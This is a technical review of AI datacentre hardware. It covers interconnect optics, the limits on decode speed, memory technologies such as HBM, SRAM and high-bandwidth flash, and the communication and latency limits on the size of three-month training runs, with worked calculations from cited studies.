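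Designers can shorten several of these steps. Some scale-up networks use error-correcting blocks half the usual length, which arrive in half the time but correct fewer errors. Some switches start forwarding a message before all of it has arrived. Others add up the accelerators' partial sums, so the accelerators don't have to pass them to each other.

An exchange can also take longer than the average delay suggests, because it ends only when its slowest participant finishes. If each of 72 accelerators has a 1 percent chance of a slow transfer, at least one of them will be slow in about half of all exchanges. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the slowest 1 percent of transfers as a separate design problem.

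### Optics in the chip package

At 200 gigabits per second per lane, a passive copper cable can't reach the next rack. The established alternative is a pluggable module at the edge of the circuit board, which turns the electrical signal into light. The signal still has to cross the board in copper first, and Kohli and Teissier estimate that this alone takes 3.5 picojoules per bit. Co-packaged optics moves the converter into the same package as the processor or switch, so the copper path is at most a few centimetres long.

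The last column applies their estimates to the 12 terabits per second that a Rubin GPU can send:

| Link at 200 Gb/s per lane | Energy per bit | Power at 12 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Passive copper, up to about 1 metre | 5 pJ | 60 W |
| Co-packaged optics from NVIDIA and Broadcom | about 8 pJ | 96 W |
| Pluggable optical module | 13.5 pJ | 162 W |

Klempa and colleagues give 15 to 19 picojoules per bit for pluggable modules that fully regenerate the signal, which would make the saving larger. Co-packaged optics still uses more energy than copper over distances that copper can cover. Kohli and Teissier expect about 2 picojoules per bit from a different laser, the VCSEL, but they are arguing for that laser in their paper. Their figure is also partly projected from a prototype that ran at 108 gigabits per second per lane.

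Using many slow lanes can save energy. At 32 gigabits per second with two voltage levels, a lane can do without most of the signal processing and error correction. Two levels can also work at a lower signal-to-noise ratio, for which Shannon's formula gives a minimum of 3, compared with 15 for four levels. Fibres are thin enough to make many lanes practical, whereas copper cables already fill the rack.

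Reliability has held co-packaged optics back. A technician can swap a pluggable module, but a faulty converter inside the package may put an expensive chip out of service. Kohli and Teissier cite a test by Meta and Broadcom in which co-packaged devices ran for more than a million device-hours without a link interruption. That is encouraging, but a cluster with 100,000 such devices would accumulate a million device-hours every ten hours.

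By early 2026, NVIDIA and Broadcom had chosen co-packaged optics for the scale-out network, while copper still dominated inside the rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix384, however, uses optical links throughout a scale-up network of 384 accelerators. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues still listed the cost and reliability of optics as an open problem for scale-up networks. They cited failure rates for conventional optical cables up to 100 times those of short copper cables. Liu and colleagues think co-packaged optics may spread with 448-gigabit lanes, for which they expect a market in 2027 or 2028.

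### Whether channel capacity caps AI

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) states that a system's token output cannot exceed the channel capacity of its interconnects, memory buses and network links. This is true, but the limit hardly constrains the transmission of the tokens themselves. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so one copper lane running at 224 gigabits per second could deliver 13 billion tokens per second. The paper cites an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens per day for all AI services in 2025, which averages at most 1.2 billion per second, so one such lane could have carried them all.

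The links mainly carry intermediate results. In the Llama example, each accelerator sends 57 KB in each of 252 exchanges, or about 14 MB per token, which is 7 million times as much data as the token contains. This ratio depends on design choices, not on a physical law. It would halve if the accelerators exchanged 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and it changes when engineers split the model differently. Calculating the maximum number of tokens a link can support therefore requires these details as well as the capacity given by Shannon's formula.

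The formula also gives the limit for only one channel, so a designer can add lanes as long as there is space for them, but with copper the space runs out. Suppose a designer wants to connect eight times as many accelerators, with the same bandwidth each and packed just as densely. The machine doubles in every dimension, so the cable length L doubles and the cross-section A available for cables quadruples. A/L² stays the same, and so does the total bandwidth the copper can carry, although the traffic has grown eightfold.

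Fibre removes that obstacle, and the price is then mostly energy and money. With pluggable modules, sending ten times Rubin's present NVLink traffic would take 1,620 watts per GPU, nearly two thirds of the 2,500 watts that a data centre has for each one. At 2 picojoules per bit it would take 240. (The minimum energy per bit that physics allows is far lower still.)

Researchers disagree about the financial cost of optical networks. Tithi and colleagues simulated clusters of about 65,000 GPUs and found that an all-optical network with the same high bandwidth between every pair of GPUs used them more fully than today's two-level design. They estimate it could also cut total cost of ownership by 20 to 30 percent because it needs fewer switches. Xu and colleagues, who consulted industry experts, consider extensive use of optics in scale-up networks economically challenging. Their view is probably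 the better guide to what companies can afford to build now, because the simulation assumes future hardware that works as planned.

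## How fast a large model can generate text

During decode, a language model must finish each token before starting the next. On-chip memory cannot hold the weights or the KV cache between tokens, so the chips read both from off-chip memory for every token.

Llama 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, needs 405 GB for its weights at one byte each. At the same precision, its cache takes up 258 KB per token of context, or 1 GB for about 4,000 tokens and 34 GB for 128,000. With a single user, nearly all the data the model reads from memory to generate each token is therefore weights.

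### The time per token

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, describe the speed of decode with a short equation:

time per token = max(compute time, memory time) + synchronisation time

Compute time is the number of operations divided by the chips' combined peak speed. Memory time is the size of the weights and cache divided by the chips' combined memory bandwidth. The chips can calculate while they read from memory, so only the longer of these two times matters. Synchronisation time is how long the chips wait for each other's partial results.

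Suppose eight chips run Llama 405B for one user with a short context, and each has 4 TB per second of memory bandwidth. The memory time is

406 × 10⁹ / (8 × 4 × 10¹²) ≈ 12.7 milliseconds.

The arithmetic would take only 0.05 milliseconds, so it has no effect on the result. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges between the chips in each of the 126 layers, at 0.2 microseconds each for a small group of chips, which adds 0.08 milliseconds. The total is about 12.8 milliseconds, or 78 tokens per second. Their figure is 86, and the two figures agree if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes, which is 10 percent more than 10¹².

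Davies and colleagues applied the equation to two sizes of Llama 3 and to DeepSeek-V3, with contexts from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens and groups of up to 128 chips. They compared chips that use HBM3e, HBM4, DRAM stacked on the processor, or only SRAM, as well as a whole wafer of SRAM.

With 128 HBM3e chips, Llama 405B reaches 776 tokens per second for one user at a context of 4,000 tokens, and 743 at 128,000. This is only nine times as fast as with 8 chips, despite using sixteen times as many. At the shorter context, reading from memory takes 0.72 milliseconds per token, and 378 exchanges between chips add another 0.57 milliseconds, because the study assumes that each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds in groups this large.

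Applying the same equation to other delays and bandwidths shows how the two interact. The speeds below are tokens per second for one user of Llama 405B on 128 chips, at a context of 4,000 tokens:

| Delay per exchange | 4 TB/s per chip (HBM3e) | 18 TB/s (HBM4) | 30 TB/s (stacked DRAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µs | 222 | 254 | 258 |
| 1.5 µs | 776 | 1,375 | 1,508 |
| 1 µs | 910 | 1,859 | 2,109 |
| 0.2 µs | 1,255 | 4,239 | 5,821 |

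Stacked DRAM has 7.5 times the bandwidth of HBM3e, but it generates text only 16 percent faster when each exchange takes 10 microseconds. When an exchange takes 0.2 microseconds, it is 4.6 times as fast. Davies and colleagues conclude that extra bandwidth is largely wasted unless exchanges take around one microsecond. Even with the slowest exchanges in the table, 128 HBM3e chips are much faster than the eight with fast exchanges, so spreading a model across many chips is still worthwhile.

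They also conclude that generating 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller models, shorter contexts or other algorithmic advances. At that speed, each token can take at most 100 microseconds. The 378 exchanges would take 76 microseconds even at 0.2 microseconds each, and reading the weights from stacked DRAM would take another 96.

#### How far to trust the model

All four authors worked at NVIDIA, which sells DRAM-based designs and so benefits from their finding that such designs are the most efficient. The equation is easy to check by hand, so the assumptions deserve more suspicion than the calculation. According to a critique of a later version, printed in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), the baseline's bandwidth of 4 TB per second is too low because NVIDIA's B200 has 8. This objection seems mistaken, because the study's chip is a single die and the B200 contains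 two. Eight of the study's chips therefore correspond to four B200s.

A more serious problem is that the 2025 version of the paper counts all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's weights as read for every token, although the model uses only about 37 billion. *Serving Intelligence*, a later set of slides by Sankaralingam, who co-wrote the paper, raises the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 from 661 tokens per second to 2,400 on 128 chips, while Llama 405B stays at about 780. The fastest model in the slides, GPT-OSS-120B, reaches 5,000. Sankaralingam now says that new algorithms become necessary on the way to 50,000 tokens per second, and the critique puts the point at about 20,000. The original threshold of 10,000 therefore applied to particular models, and models with fewer active weights and fewer layers can pass it.

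The equation also assumes almost perfect software. Davies and colleagues timed one large matrix-vector product on an H100, and it took 736 microseconds instead of the predicted 146. They attribute the difference to the delay in starting each GPU program and to data arriving in the cache too late. A detailed simulation of an unnamed commercial chip gave 283 tokens per second for Llama 405B, where the simple model gave 495. The model's speeds are best treated as upper limits that good engineering can approach.

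### Serving many users together

Users served together share the reading of the weights, but each has a separate cache. The table shows how much data the chips have to read for each token they generate:

| Users | Context of 4,000 tokens | Context of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 406 GB | 439 GB |
| 32 | 14 GB | 46 GB |
| 256 | 2.6 GB | 35 GB |

With long contexts, the amount of data read per token cannot fall below 34 GB, the size of one user's cache. Adding users beyond the first few dozen therefore saves little bandwidth but takes up a lot of memory. The weights and 32 long caches total 1,487 GB, more than five Rubin GPUs can hold.

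Once the caches fill the memory, the chips have to read all of it at every step. A chip with 96 GB of memory and 4 TB per second of bandwidth takes 24 milliseconds to do this, so each user gets about 42 tokens per second. This is why very different models generate 41 to 43 tokens per second per user in many of the study's results for full memory. With full memory, the 128 chips serve about 380 users of Llama 405B with long contexts and produce 16,000 tokens per second in total, compared with 743 when they serve a single user.

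With short contexts, the same memory has room for about 12,000 users. Their combined arithmetic takes around 35 milliseconds per step, longer than reading the whole memory, so each user gets only 28 tokens per second. Arithmetic therefore limits speed here, although memory bandwidth is usually the limit during decode.

Providers can also operate between these extremes. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama on 128 chips with short contexts, Davies and colleagues find that reducing each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second increases the tokens per watt nearly 30-fold. By their equation, this comes from serving 32 users instead of one. The slowdown is small because the caches are small and most of the time goes to synchronisation, which all the users share.

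### Reading less for each token

#### Fewer bits per weight

Storing Llama 405B's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the weight data the chips must read. On eight chips, this almost doubles the speed for one user, from 86 to 171 tokens per second. On 128 chips, the speed rises only from 776 to about 1,080, because the chips take as long as before to exchange data with each other. Using fewer bits can also reduce a model's accuracy, so developers often do it for only some of the weights.

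For a provider with many users, the main benefit of storing weights in fewer bits may be the memory it saves. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) gives a size of 795 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and stores most of them in 4 bits. At 16 bits per weight, the model would need 3,200 GB before storing any user's cache.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, and so 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, for each token. At one byte per weight, generating a token for a single user requires reading 37 GB of weights, about an eleventh of what Llama 405B requires.

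With a delay of 0.2 microseconds per exchange, DeepSeek-V3 could just reach 10,000 tokens per second, which allows 100 microseconds per token. The model has 61 layers with three exchanges each, so synchronisation takes 37 microseconds. Davies and colleagues allow another 46 microseconds for sending tokens to experts, and reading the active weights takes 16 microseconds on 128 chips with HBM4, which brings the total to 99. The 0.2 microsecond delay is the optimistic assumption, since they assume 1.5 microseconds for groups of this size.

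The saving in memory traffic shrinks as more users join, because their tokens go to different experts. If tokens are assigned to experts at random, 32 users need about 64 percent of the experts in each layer. The chips then read 434 GB per step, or 14 GB per token, slightly more than for Llama 405B with 32 users. With 256 users they read nearly all 671 GB. The model still does far less arithmetic per token than Llama 405B.

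*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) calculates how many users it takes to keep the arithmetic units busy. A B200 needs about 281 operations per byte read at 16-bit precision, which means about 281 tokens per expert. On average, each expert receives only one token in 32. The service therefore needs

281 × 256 / 8 ≈ 9,000

users at once. Many GPUs have to share such a load, and they have to send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts and then collect the results.

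Spreading the experts across more GPUs also reduces how much each GPU has to read from memory. Kimi K2.5 has 384 experts per layer, and SemiAnalysis explains that with four GPUs, each has to read up to 96 of them at every step, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. With 16 GPUs, each holds 24 experts and uses them for tokens from all 16 GPUs, so each expert it reads serves more users.

Generation speed also depends on the links between GPUs. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* simulates 32 B200s serving 128 users each and finds that one exchange of data between them takes 18 microseconds over NVLink and 152 over InfiniBand. DeepSeek-R1 has 58 layers with experts and needs two exchanges in each, so the exchanges add about 2 milliseconds per token over NVLink and almost 18 over InfiniBand.

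Popular experts cause another delay, because every GPU has to wait for the busiest one. In a group of 256 GPUs, each GPU holds one expert per layer, so a popular expert overloads its GPU. In a group of 32, each GPU holds eight, and busy and quiet experts partly balance out. In the simulations, several small groups therefore do better when demand is very uneven. One large group does better for long contexts, because it stores the experts only once and has more room for caches.

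#### Latent attention

The KV cache can also shrink. GPT-3, from 2020, stores a separate key and value for each attention head, which takes up 4.5 MB per token of context at 16 bits per number. DeepSeek-R1 uses latent attention, which instead stores one short vector per layer. This vector has 512 numbers from which every head can reconstruct its keys and values, and 64 more for the token's position. It takes up 68.6 KB per token across all layers, 67 times less than GPT-3.

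*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* finds that 32 B200s have enough memory to serve 124 users of GPT-3 or 7,360 of DeepSeek-R1 at once, with contexts of 8,192 tokens, although DeepSeek-R1 has almost four times as many weights. Keeping the GPUs busy with DeepSeek-R1 would take 9,000 users, and storing its weights in 8 bits frees enough memory for that many.

Reconstructing every key at each step would take a great deal of arithmetic and memory, but the chips can avoid it by changing the order of multiplication. If q is a query, W the matrix that reconstructs keys and c a stored vector, then

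q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

The left side needs a matrix multiplication for every earlier token. On the right side, the chip transforms the query once and compares the result directly with the stored vectors. All 128 heads can then use the same vectors, which raises the number of operations per byte read from memory from about one in ordinary attention to about 100. If the chip also reuses each vector for the values, the number rises to about 200, close to the 281 that a B200 needs to use its full computing speed.

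The new order quadruples the arithmetic of the comparison. This slows attention by up to 2.2 times during prefill, so a server should use the new order only for decode. Dividing the heads among several GPUs also no longer helps much, because each GPU would need the whole cache. The server can instead divide the users among the GPUs.

#### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, and supplies the next token itself. If it accepts each of four drafted tokens with a probability of 80 percent, a pass yields

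(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4

tokens on average. Llama 405B still reads its weights only once per pass, so the speed on eight chips would rise from 86 to about 290 tokens per second, minus the time for drafting.

Drafting saves much less reading in a mixture-of-experts model, because the five tokens in a pass use different experts. If each token's experts are selected independently, DeepSeek-R1 reads about 113 GB per pass instead of 37 GB. That is 33 GB for each token it keeps, only a tenth less than without drafting. Drafting also reduces the number of synchronisations per token, which matters more on a large group of chips.

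Speculative decoding helps most when there are few users. Once a large batch keeps the arithmetic units busy, checking tokens that the model then rejects takes capacity away from other users.

### Measured speeds in 2026

SemiAnalysis calculates that GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, reads about 21 GB of 4-bit weights per token. A server with eight B200s has 64 TB per second of memory bandwidth, which would allow about 3,000 tokens per second for one user without speculative decoding, but real GPUs generate far fewer.

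The best measured speed for an 8-bit version on such a server is 500 tokens per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. At 8 bits the model reads about twice as much data, so the bandwidth would allow roughly 1,500 tokens per second, three times the measured speed. The server needed special software called TileRT to reach 500. A GPU normally runs a long series of small programs for each token and loses time between them. TileRT combines them into one program that runs continuously and overlaps reading, calculation and communication.

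Better hardware may not close this gap, because each GPU generation has doubled or tripled memory bandwidth without shortening the delay before the first byte arrives. The problem also affects small models on a single GPU. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* measures models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA GPUs and finds that bandwidth only partly explains their speed.

In 2025, NVIDIA announced a speed of more than 1,000 tokens per second for one user of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on eight Blackwell GPUs. Ordinary services can be much slower. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a report by the small provider Umans, gives 50 to 64 tokens per second for the slower requests in a lightly loaded test.

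AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* reports a total output across all users of about 5,370 tokens per second per GPU for trillion-parameter Kimi models with 4-bit weights. Four GPUs can hold such a model and would together produce about 21,500 tokens per second.

Even 50 tokens per second is faster than most people read, but many models now reason at length before they answer. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning take more than three minutes at 50 tokens per second and 20 seconds at 500.

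### SRAM and whole wafers

Davies and colleagues' five chips trade capacity for bandwidth. The last two columns follow from their specifications:

| Memory | Bandwidth per chip | Capacity | Time to read it all | Chips needed to hold Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e | 4 TB/s | 96 GB | 24 ms | 5 |
| HBM4 | 18 TB/s | 192 GB | 11 ms | 3 |
| DRAM on the processor | 30 TB/s | 36 GB | 1.2 ms | 12 |
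| SRAM | 117 TB/s | 0.5 GB | 4.4 µs | about 790 |
| Wafer of SRAM | 2,250 TB/s | 11 GB | 4.9 µs | 37 |

An SRAM chip can read everything it holds more than 200,000 times per second, but it takes nearly 800 chips to hold the model. The study splits a layer over at most 128 chips, so each token passes through several groups of chips, one at a time. Reading all the weights still takes just 25 microseconds, but the exchanges between chips take 0.57 milliseconds, as they do with HBM. The resulting speed is about 1,700 tokens per second, little more than twice the speed with HBM, even though each SRAM chip has 29 times the bandwidth.

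A wafer-sized chip synchronises faster because its parts can exchange results without sending them off the silicon. The study assumes each exchange takes 0.8 microseconds on the wafer, which gives about 2,100 tokens per second for Llama 405B.

The cost of each design depends on how fast the service has to be. Davies and colleagues assume one watt per square millimetre of processor, so 790 SRAM chips would draw more than 600 kilowatts, compared with about 100 kilowatts for the processors in a 128-chip HBM group. For the smaller Llama at ordinary speeds, they find that SRAM and wafer designs deliver almost ten times fewer tokens per watt than the others. At the highest speeds the order reverses, and the wafer delivers at least ten times as many tokens per watt as HBM. These figures use power as a stand-in for price and leave out the power for communication between chips.

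A wafer or SRAM machine therefore makes most sense for customers who use a model of moderate size and will pay extra for speed. Long contexts are a problem even for small models, because 32 users of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, with 128,000 tokens each, together need about 690 GB for their caches alone.

### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash, a proposal by the flash manufacturer Sandisk, goes the other way. It stacks flash dies as HBM stacks DRAM dies, and reads from a great many parts of each die at once to make up for flash's long delays. Ma and Patterson give these rough figures for one stack:

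| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Delay before data arrive | microseconds | 10 to 100 ns |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Power | up to 80 W | 40 W |

The flash stack has ten times the capacity but no more bandwidth, so reading all of it takes 0.3 seconds. If a model had to read the whole stack for every token, it would produce about three tokens per second. Flash is more useful for data that a server should keep nearby but reads only in part, such as rarely chosen experts or the caches of idle conversations.

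In *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated GPUs with all their HBM replaced by flash, allowing at most 0.1 seconds per token. Eight flash GPUs could serve 1.7 to 5.3 times as many users as eight HBM GPUs. In most cases, a single flash GPU could also serve more users than an eight-GPU HBM system served per GPU, while the HBM system needed at least four GPUs just to hold the models. But these gains assume that flash reaches Sandisk's target bandwidth. Existing fast flash reads at most 0.26 TB per second from 16 dies. At 0.35 TB per second per stack, the flash GPUs often served fewer users than the HBM GPUs.

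Flash may also wear out. Its cells survive about 100,000 rounds of erasing and rewriting, and Son and colleagues find that storing users' caches in flash would exceed this limit over three years in most cases. Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, report a more hopeful result for a system that uses both kinds of memory and writes to flash less often. In one simulation, a scheduler that admits fewer users and reuses more of their stored caches extends the flash's life from one year to almost 14.

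They also find that flash can raise total output while making each user wait longer for each token. With GLM-5.2 on 16 simulated GPUs, their fastest flash design finished a set of tasks in 3,531 seconds instead of 7,959, but the average time per token rose from 161 to 182 milliseconds. The added memory avoids recomputing old caches and lets more users run at once, but it doesn't make a single step faster.

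Oliveira and colleagues store only the weights in flash and keep the caches in HBM. They estimate that serving users at 20 tokens per second this way would take about a third as many GPUs as using HBM alone. Even weights need some rewriting, because reading one page of flash slightly disturbs the others in its block. A block's data has to move to a fresh place after 100,000 to a million reads, and one full pass through its 1,024 pages counts as 1,024 reads. At 20 passes per second, a block reaches that limit within a minute. The design in *FLINT* moves the data in the background so the GPU doesn't have to wait, but every move uses up an erase cycle.

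### Is arithmetic the wrong thing to improve?

Ma and Patterson argue that accelerator designers have concentrated on arithmetic, while serving mostly needs better memory and faster communication. Training benefits from high peak arithmetic rates, and chips for serving began as smaller versions of chips for training. Decode has different requirements, and Ma and Patterson know of no GPU or TPU designed solely for it.

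They expect current trends in AI to widen the mismatch. Mixture-of-experts models need more memory capacity and more communication. Reasoning models write more tokens per answer, and long contexts enlarge the cache. Of the trends they list, only diffusion, which generates a whole output at once and refines it in several passes, mainly needs more arithmetic, which they consider relatively easy to supply. Memory is getting harder to supply, and the price of HBM has risen both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth.

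They argue that delay matters more than bandwidth for communication between chips, because decode sends many small messages. Davies and colleagues' results support this for small numbers of users, but it is less true of large batches. For Llama 405B running on eight chips, each chip sends 57 KB per exchange with one user and almost 15 MB with 256 users, which takes Rubin's NVLink about 10 microseconds to send. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* names link bandwidth, along with uneven demand for experts, as the main limit on large services.

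That paper also contradicts Ma and Patterson on memory. It finds that with latent attention and thousands of users, decode comes close to balancing arithmetic and memory bandwidth, and it concludes that special hardware to speed up attention is unnecessary. The disagreement depends largely on how many users share a machine and how long they are willing to wait. A provider that aims for the cheapest tokens can collect large batches and use most of its arithmetic capacity. Batches have to stay small for a voice assistant or a programmer waiting for an agent, which makes Ma and Patterson's case strong for those uses.

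Their remedies for delay include networks with fewer hops and chips that put small incoming messages straight into SRAM. They also suggest that a chip could use an earlier result instead of waiting for a late message, if the answer stays good enough. More memory per chip would also help, because fewer chips would have to exchange results.

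## How large a three-month training run can be

Given enough time, a small cluster could train any model that fits in its memory. But a run is only worthwhile if it ends within months, because a developer could otherwise start later with better chips and algorithms. A run that starts t years before a fixed end date gets t years of computing, but its technology is t years older than what is available at the end. If technology improves by a factor of e^g per year, the value of the run is proportional to t × e^(−gt), which is highest at t = 1/g. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training algorithms improve threefold per year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold. This makes g about 1.4 and the longest sensible run about 8.6 months. Training times at the frontier have grown by about 1.4 times per year since 2020 and should reach that length around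 2027.

After that, larger runs will need more computing per month. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that in a three-month run on H100s, communication starts to waste a lot of the chips' time above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, they estimate, a run can't finish in three months with any number of chips. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

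### Four ways to divide the work

Training repeats one step many times. The model processes a batch of tokens, calculates a gradient for each weight and updates the weights. Developers can divide this step among chips in four ways.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model, called a replica, and a share of the batch. The replicas work independently until the end of the step, when they sum their gradients in an all-reduce.

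Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. Each chip holds part of every weight matrix and produces only part of the result, so the chips must add up partial sums in every layer, on both the forward and the backward pass.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers. When a chip has finished its layers, it sends the activations to the next one. This takes little bandwidth but leaves chips idle. If a whole batch went through eight stages in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into m microbatches that follow each other through the P stages, which are then idle for

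(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

of the time. With eight stages, that is 47 percent for 8 microbatches and 18 percent for 32. A newer schedule removes the idle time altogether. On the backward pass, earlier stages have to wait for the gradients of the activations but not for those of the weights, so each stage can calculate its weight gradients when it has nothing else to do. This takes at least 2P − 1 microbatches and about twice the memory.

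Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. It puts different experts on different chips and sends each token's activations to the chip that has its expert.

The table applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas to a model with 100 layers and 121 billion weights, trained on batches of 4 million tokens. Each row divides the work eight ways by one method alone. (The row for expert parallelism assumes eight experts per layer, of which each token uses one.)

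| Method | What the chips send | When | Numbers sent per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Activations | Between stages | 0.7 trillion |
| Data | Gradients | Once per update | 1.7 trillion |
| Expert | Activations | Between layers | 8.5 trillion |
| Tensor | Partial sums | Within every layer | 138 trillion |

Tensor parallelism needs by far the most bandwidth, so developers usually keep it within a group of chips connected by NVLink or something similar. They can also combine the methods, which multiplies the number of GPUs a run can use. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers combined 64 replicas, 8 pipeline stages and 8-way tensor parallelism to use 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

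Tensor parallelism becomes more attractive in very large clusters because it can cut a weight matrix along both its rows and its columns. Its total traffic then grows only with the square root of the number of pieces, while traffic from data and pipeline parallelism grows in direct proportion to the number of replicas and stages. If network traffic were the only concern, a cluster 16 times as large should have twice as many replicas, twice as many stages and four times as much tensor parallelism.

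### Why more chips need more bandwidth

With data parallelism, each replica receives almost two numbers per weight for every update, regardless of the number of replicas. Adding replicas shrinks each one's share of the batch, so each does less arithmetic between exchanges. If 800 replicas split a batch of 4 million tokens, each processes 5,000 tokens. At three multiply-accumulates per weight per token, each replica does 15,000 per weight, or about 7,500 per number received. An H100 with a 50 GB per second network link can do about 20,000 multiply-accumulates at 16 bits in the time it takes to receive one number. At this batch size, the exchange therefore takes longer than the arithmetic beyond about 300 replicas.

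However developers divide a matrix multiplication, spreading it over more chips raises the bandwidth each chip needs. The multiplication can be pictured as a box whose sides are the two dimensions of the weight matrix and the number of tokens. The box's volume represents the arithmetic, and the surface area of each chip's piece determines how much data that chip has to exchange. Traffic is lowest when every piece is a cube. If the same box is divided among eight times as many chips, each cube's sides are half as long, so each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but exchanges a quarter of the data, and needs twice the bandwidth to stay busy.

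Larger models have larger boxes, but the box grows more slowly than the number of chips needed to finish training in the same time. Under the usual rule for training, a model with ten times as many weights also needs ten times as much text, so it takes a hundred times the arithmetic and a hundred times as many chips. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions about batch size and depth, the box grows only about tenfold. The rest of the extra work comes from more layers and more updates, which have to happen one after another.

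### The latency limit

The Chinchilla rule comes from a 2022 DeepMind study and is named after the study's model. It recommends training on about 20 tokens of text per weight. A model with N weights and a batch size of b tokens therefore needs 20N/b updates.

In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each of the L layers has two matrix multiplications that must happen in sequence on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. If each takes at least t_L seconds, including the exchange of results, an update takes at least 4L × t_L, no matter how many chips share the work. The whole run has to fit into the available time t:

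4L × t_L × 20N/b ≤ t

The largest possible model therefore has

N = t × b / (80 × L × t_L)

weights. For t_L, the paper uses 9 microseconds. About half of that is the shortest time in which an A100, the H100's predecessor, completed even a tiny matrix multiplication with standard software. The rest is for the network. With three months (7.9 million seconds), a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers,

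N = 7.9 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10⁶ / (80 × 100 × 9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴

or 440 trillion weights. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight and token, so the run would take 6 × N × 20N = 120N², or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. It would make 2.2 billion updates of 3.6 milliseconds each.

Current runs are far below this limit. One matrix multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B took about a millisecond, a hundred times longer than the assumed delay. But adding more chips can't overcome the limit, because it doesn't shorten the time chips spend waiting for a signal. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of GPU performance.

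Developers often use more than 20 tokens per weight because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run, but this lowers the limit. At 100 tokens per weight, the largest model that can finish training in three months has a fifth as many weights as at 20, and the limit also falls to a fifth, about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### The earlier fall in utilisation

As training runs grow, chips begin to spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic long before latency prevents further growth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count utilisation as having fallen once it drops below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. To estimate when this happens, they treat a server with eight GPUs as one large chip and ask how small a piece of work it can do efficiently.

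Call this smallest piece a block of d × d weights, multiplied by the activations of n tokens. The network determines d. For each piece, the server does 6d²n multiply-accumulates and receives about 8dn numbers. If C is the number of multiply-accumulates it can do per second and B the number of values it can receive, the two take equally long when

d = 4C / 3B

For a server with H100s at 16 bits, d is about 26,400. Memory bandwidth determines n, the number of tokens in each group, because the server has to read and rewrite the running sum of each weight's gradient once per group. For the H100 server, n has to be about 591.

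The next step is to count how many such pieces a run contains. Each layer has two matrices with N/2L weights each, so a matrix divides into N/(2Ld²) blocks. With one pipeline stage per layer, a replica can use L times that many servers, or N/2d². The pipeline needs about 2L microbatches of n tokens to avoid idle time, so a batch of b tokens is enough for b/(2Ln) replicas. Multiplying the two gives the largest cluster that can stay busy:

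b × N / (4 × L × n × d²)

A cluster of this size has to complete the whole run in time t. Setting its output equal to 120N² FLOP and solving for the size of the run gives

T = (1/480) × (b/L × C × t / (n × d²))²

With the same batch size, depth and duration as before, T is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This corresponds to a model with 13 trillion weights and a cluster of 2.5 million H100s. At the September 2024 rental price cited in the paper, $3.50 per GPU per hour, three months on that cluster would cost about $19 billion.

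A full simulation, which tries every way of dividing the work, gives the same figure. For the older A100 it gives 3 × 10²⁸, slightly more than for the H100. An H100 server does arithmetic three times as fast as an A100 server but has only about twice the network and memory bandwidth, so it's harder to keep busy. Lower utilisation leaves some of the arithmetic a developer has paid for unused, but it doesn't make the H100 the slower server.

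Runs above this threshold are possible but expensive. Once bandwidth limits a given model, doubling the number of GPUs makes training only about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast. More bandwidth would help until latency begins to lower utilisation too, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a ninth of the final limit. The simulation shows how much better hardware could gain for dense models, which use all their weights for every token:

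| Hardware | Utilisation falls at |
|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
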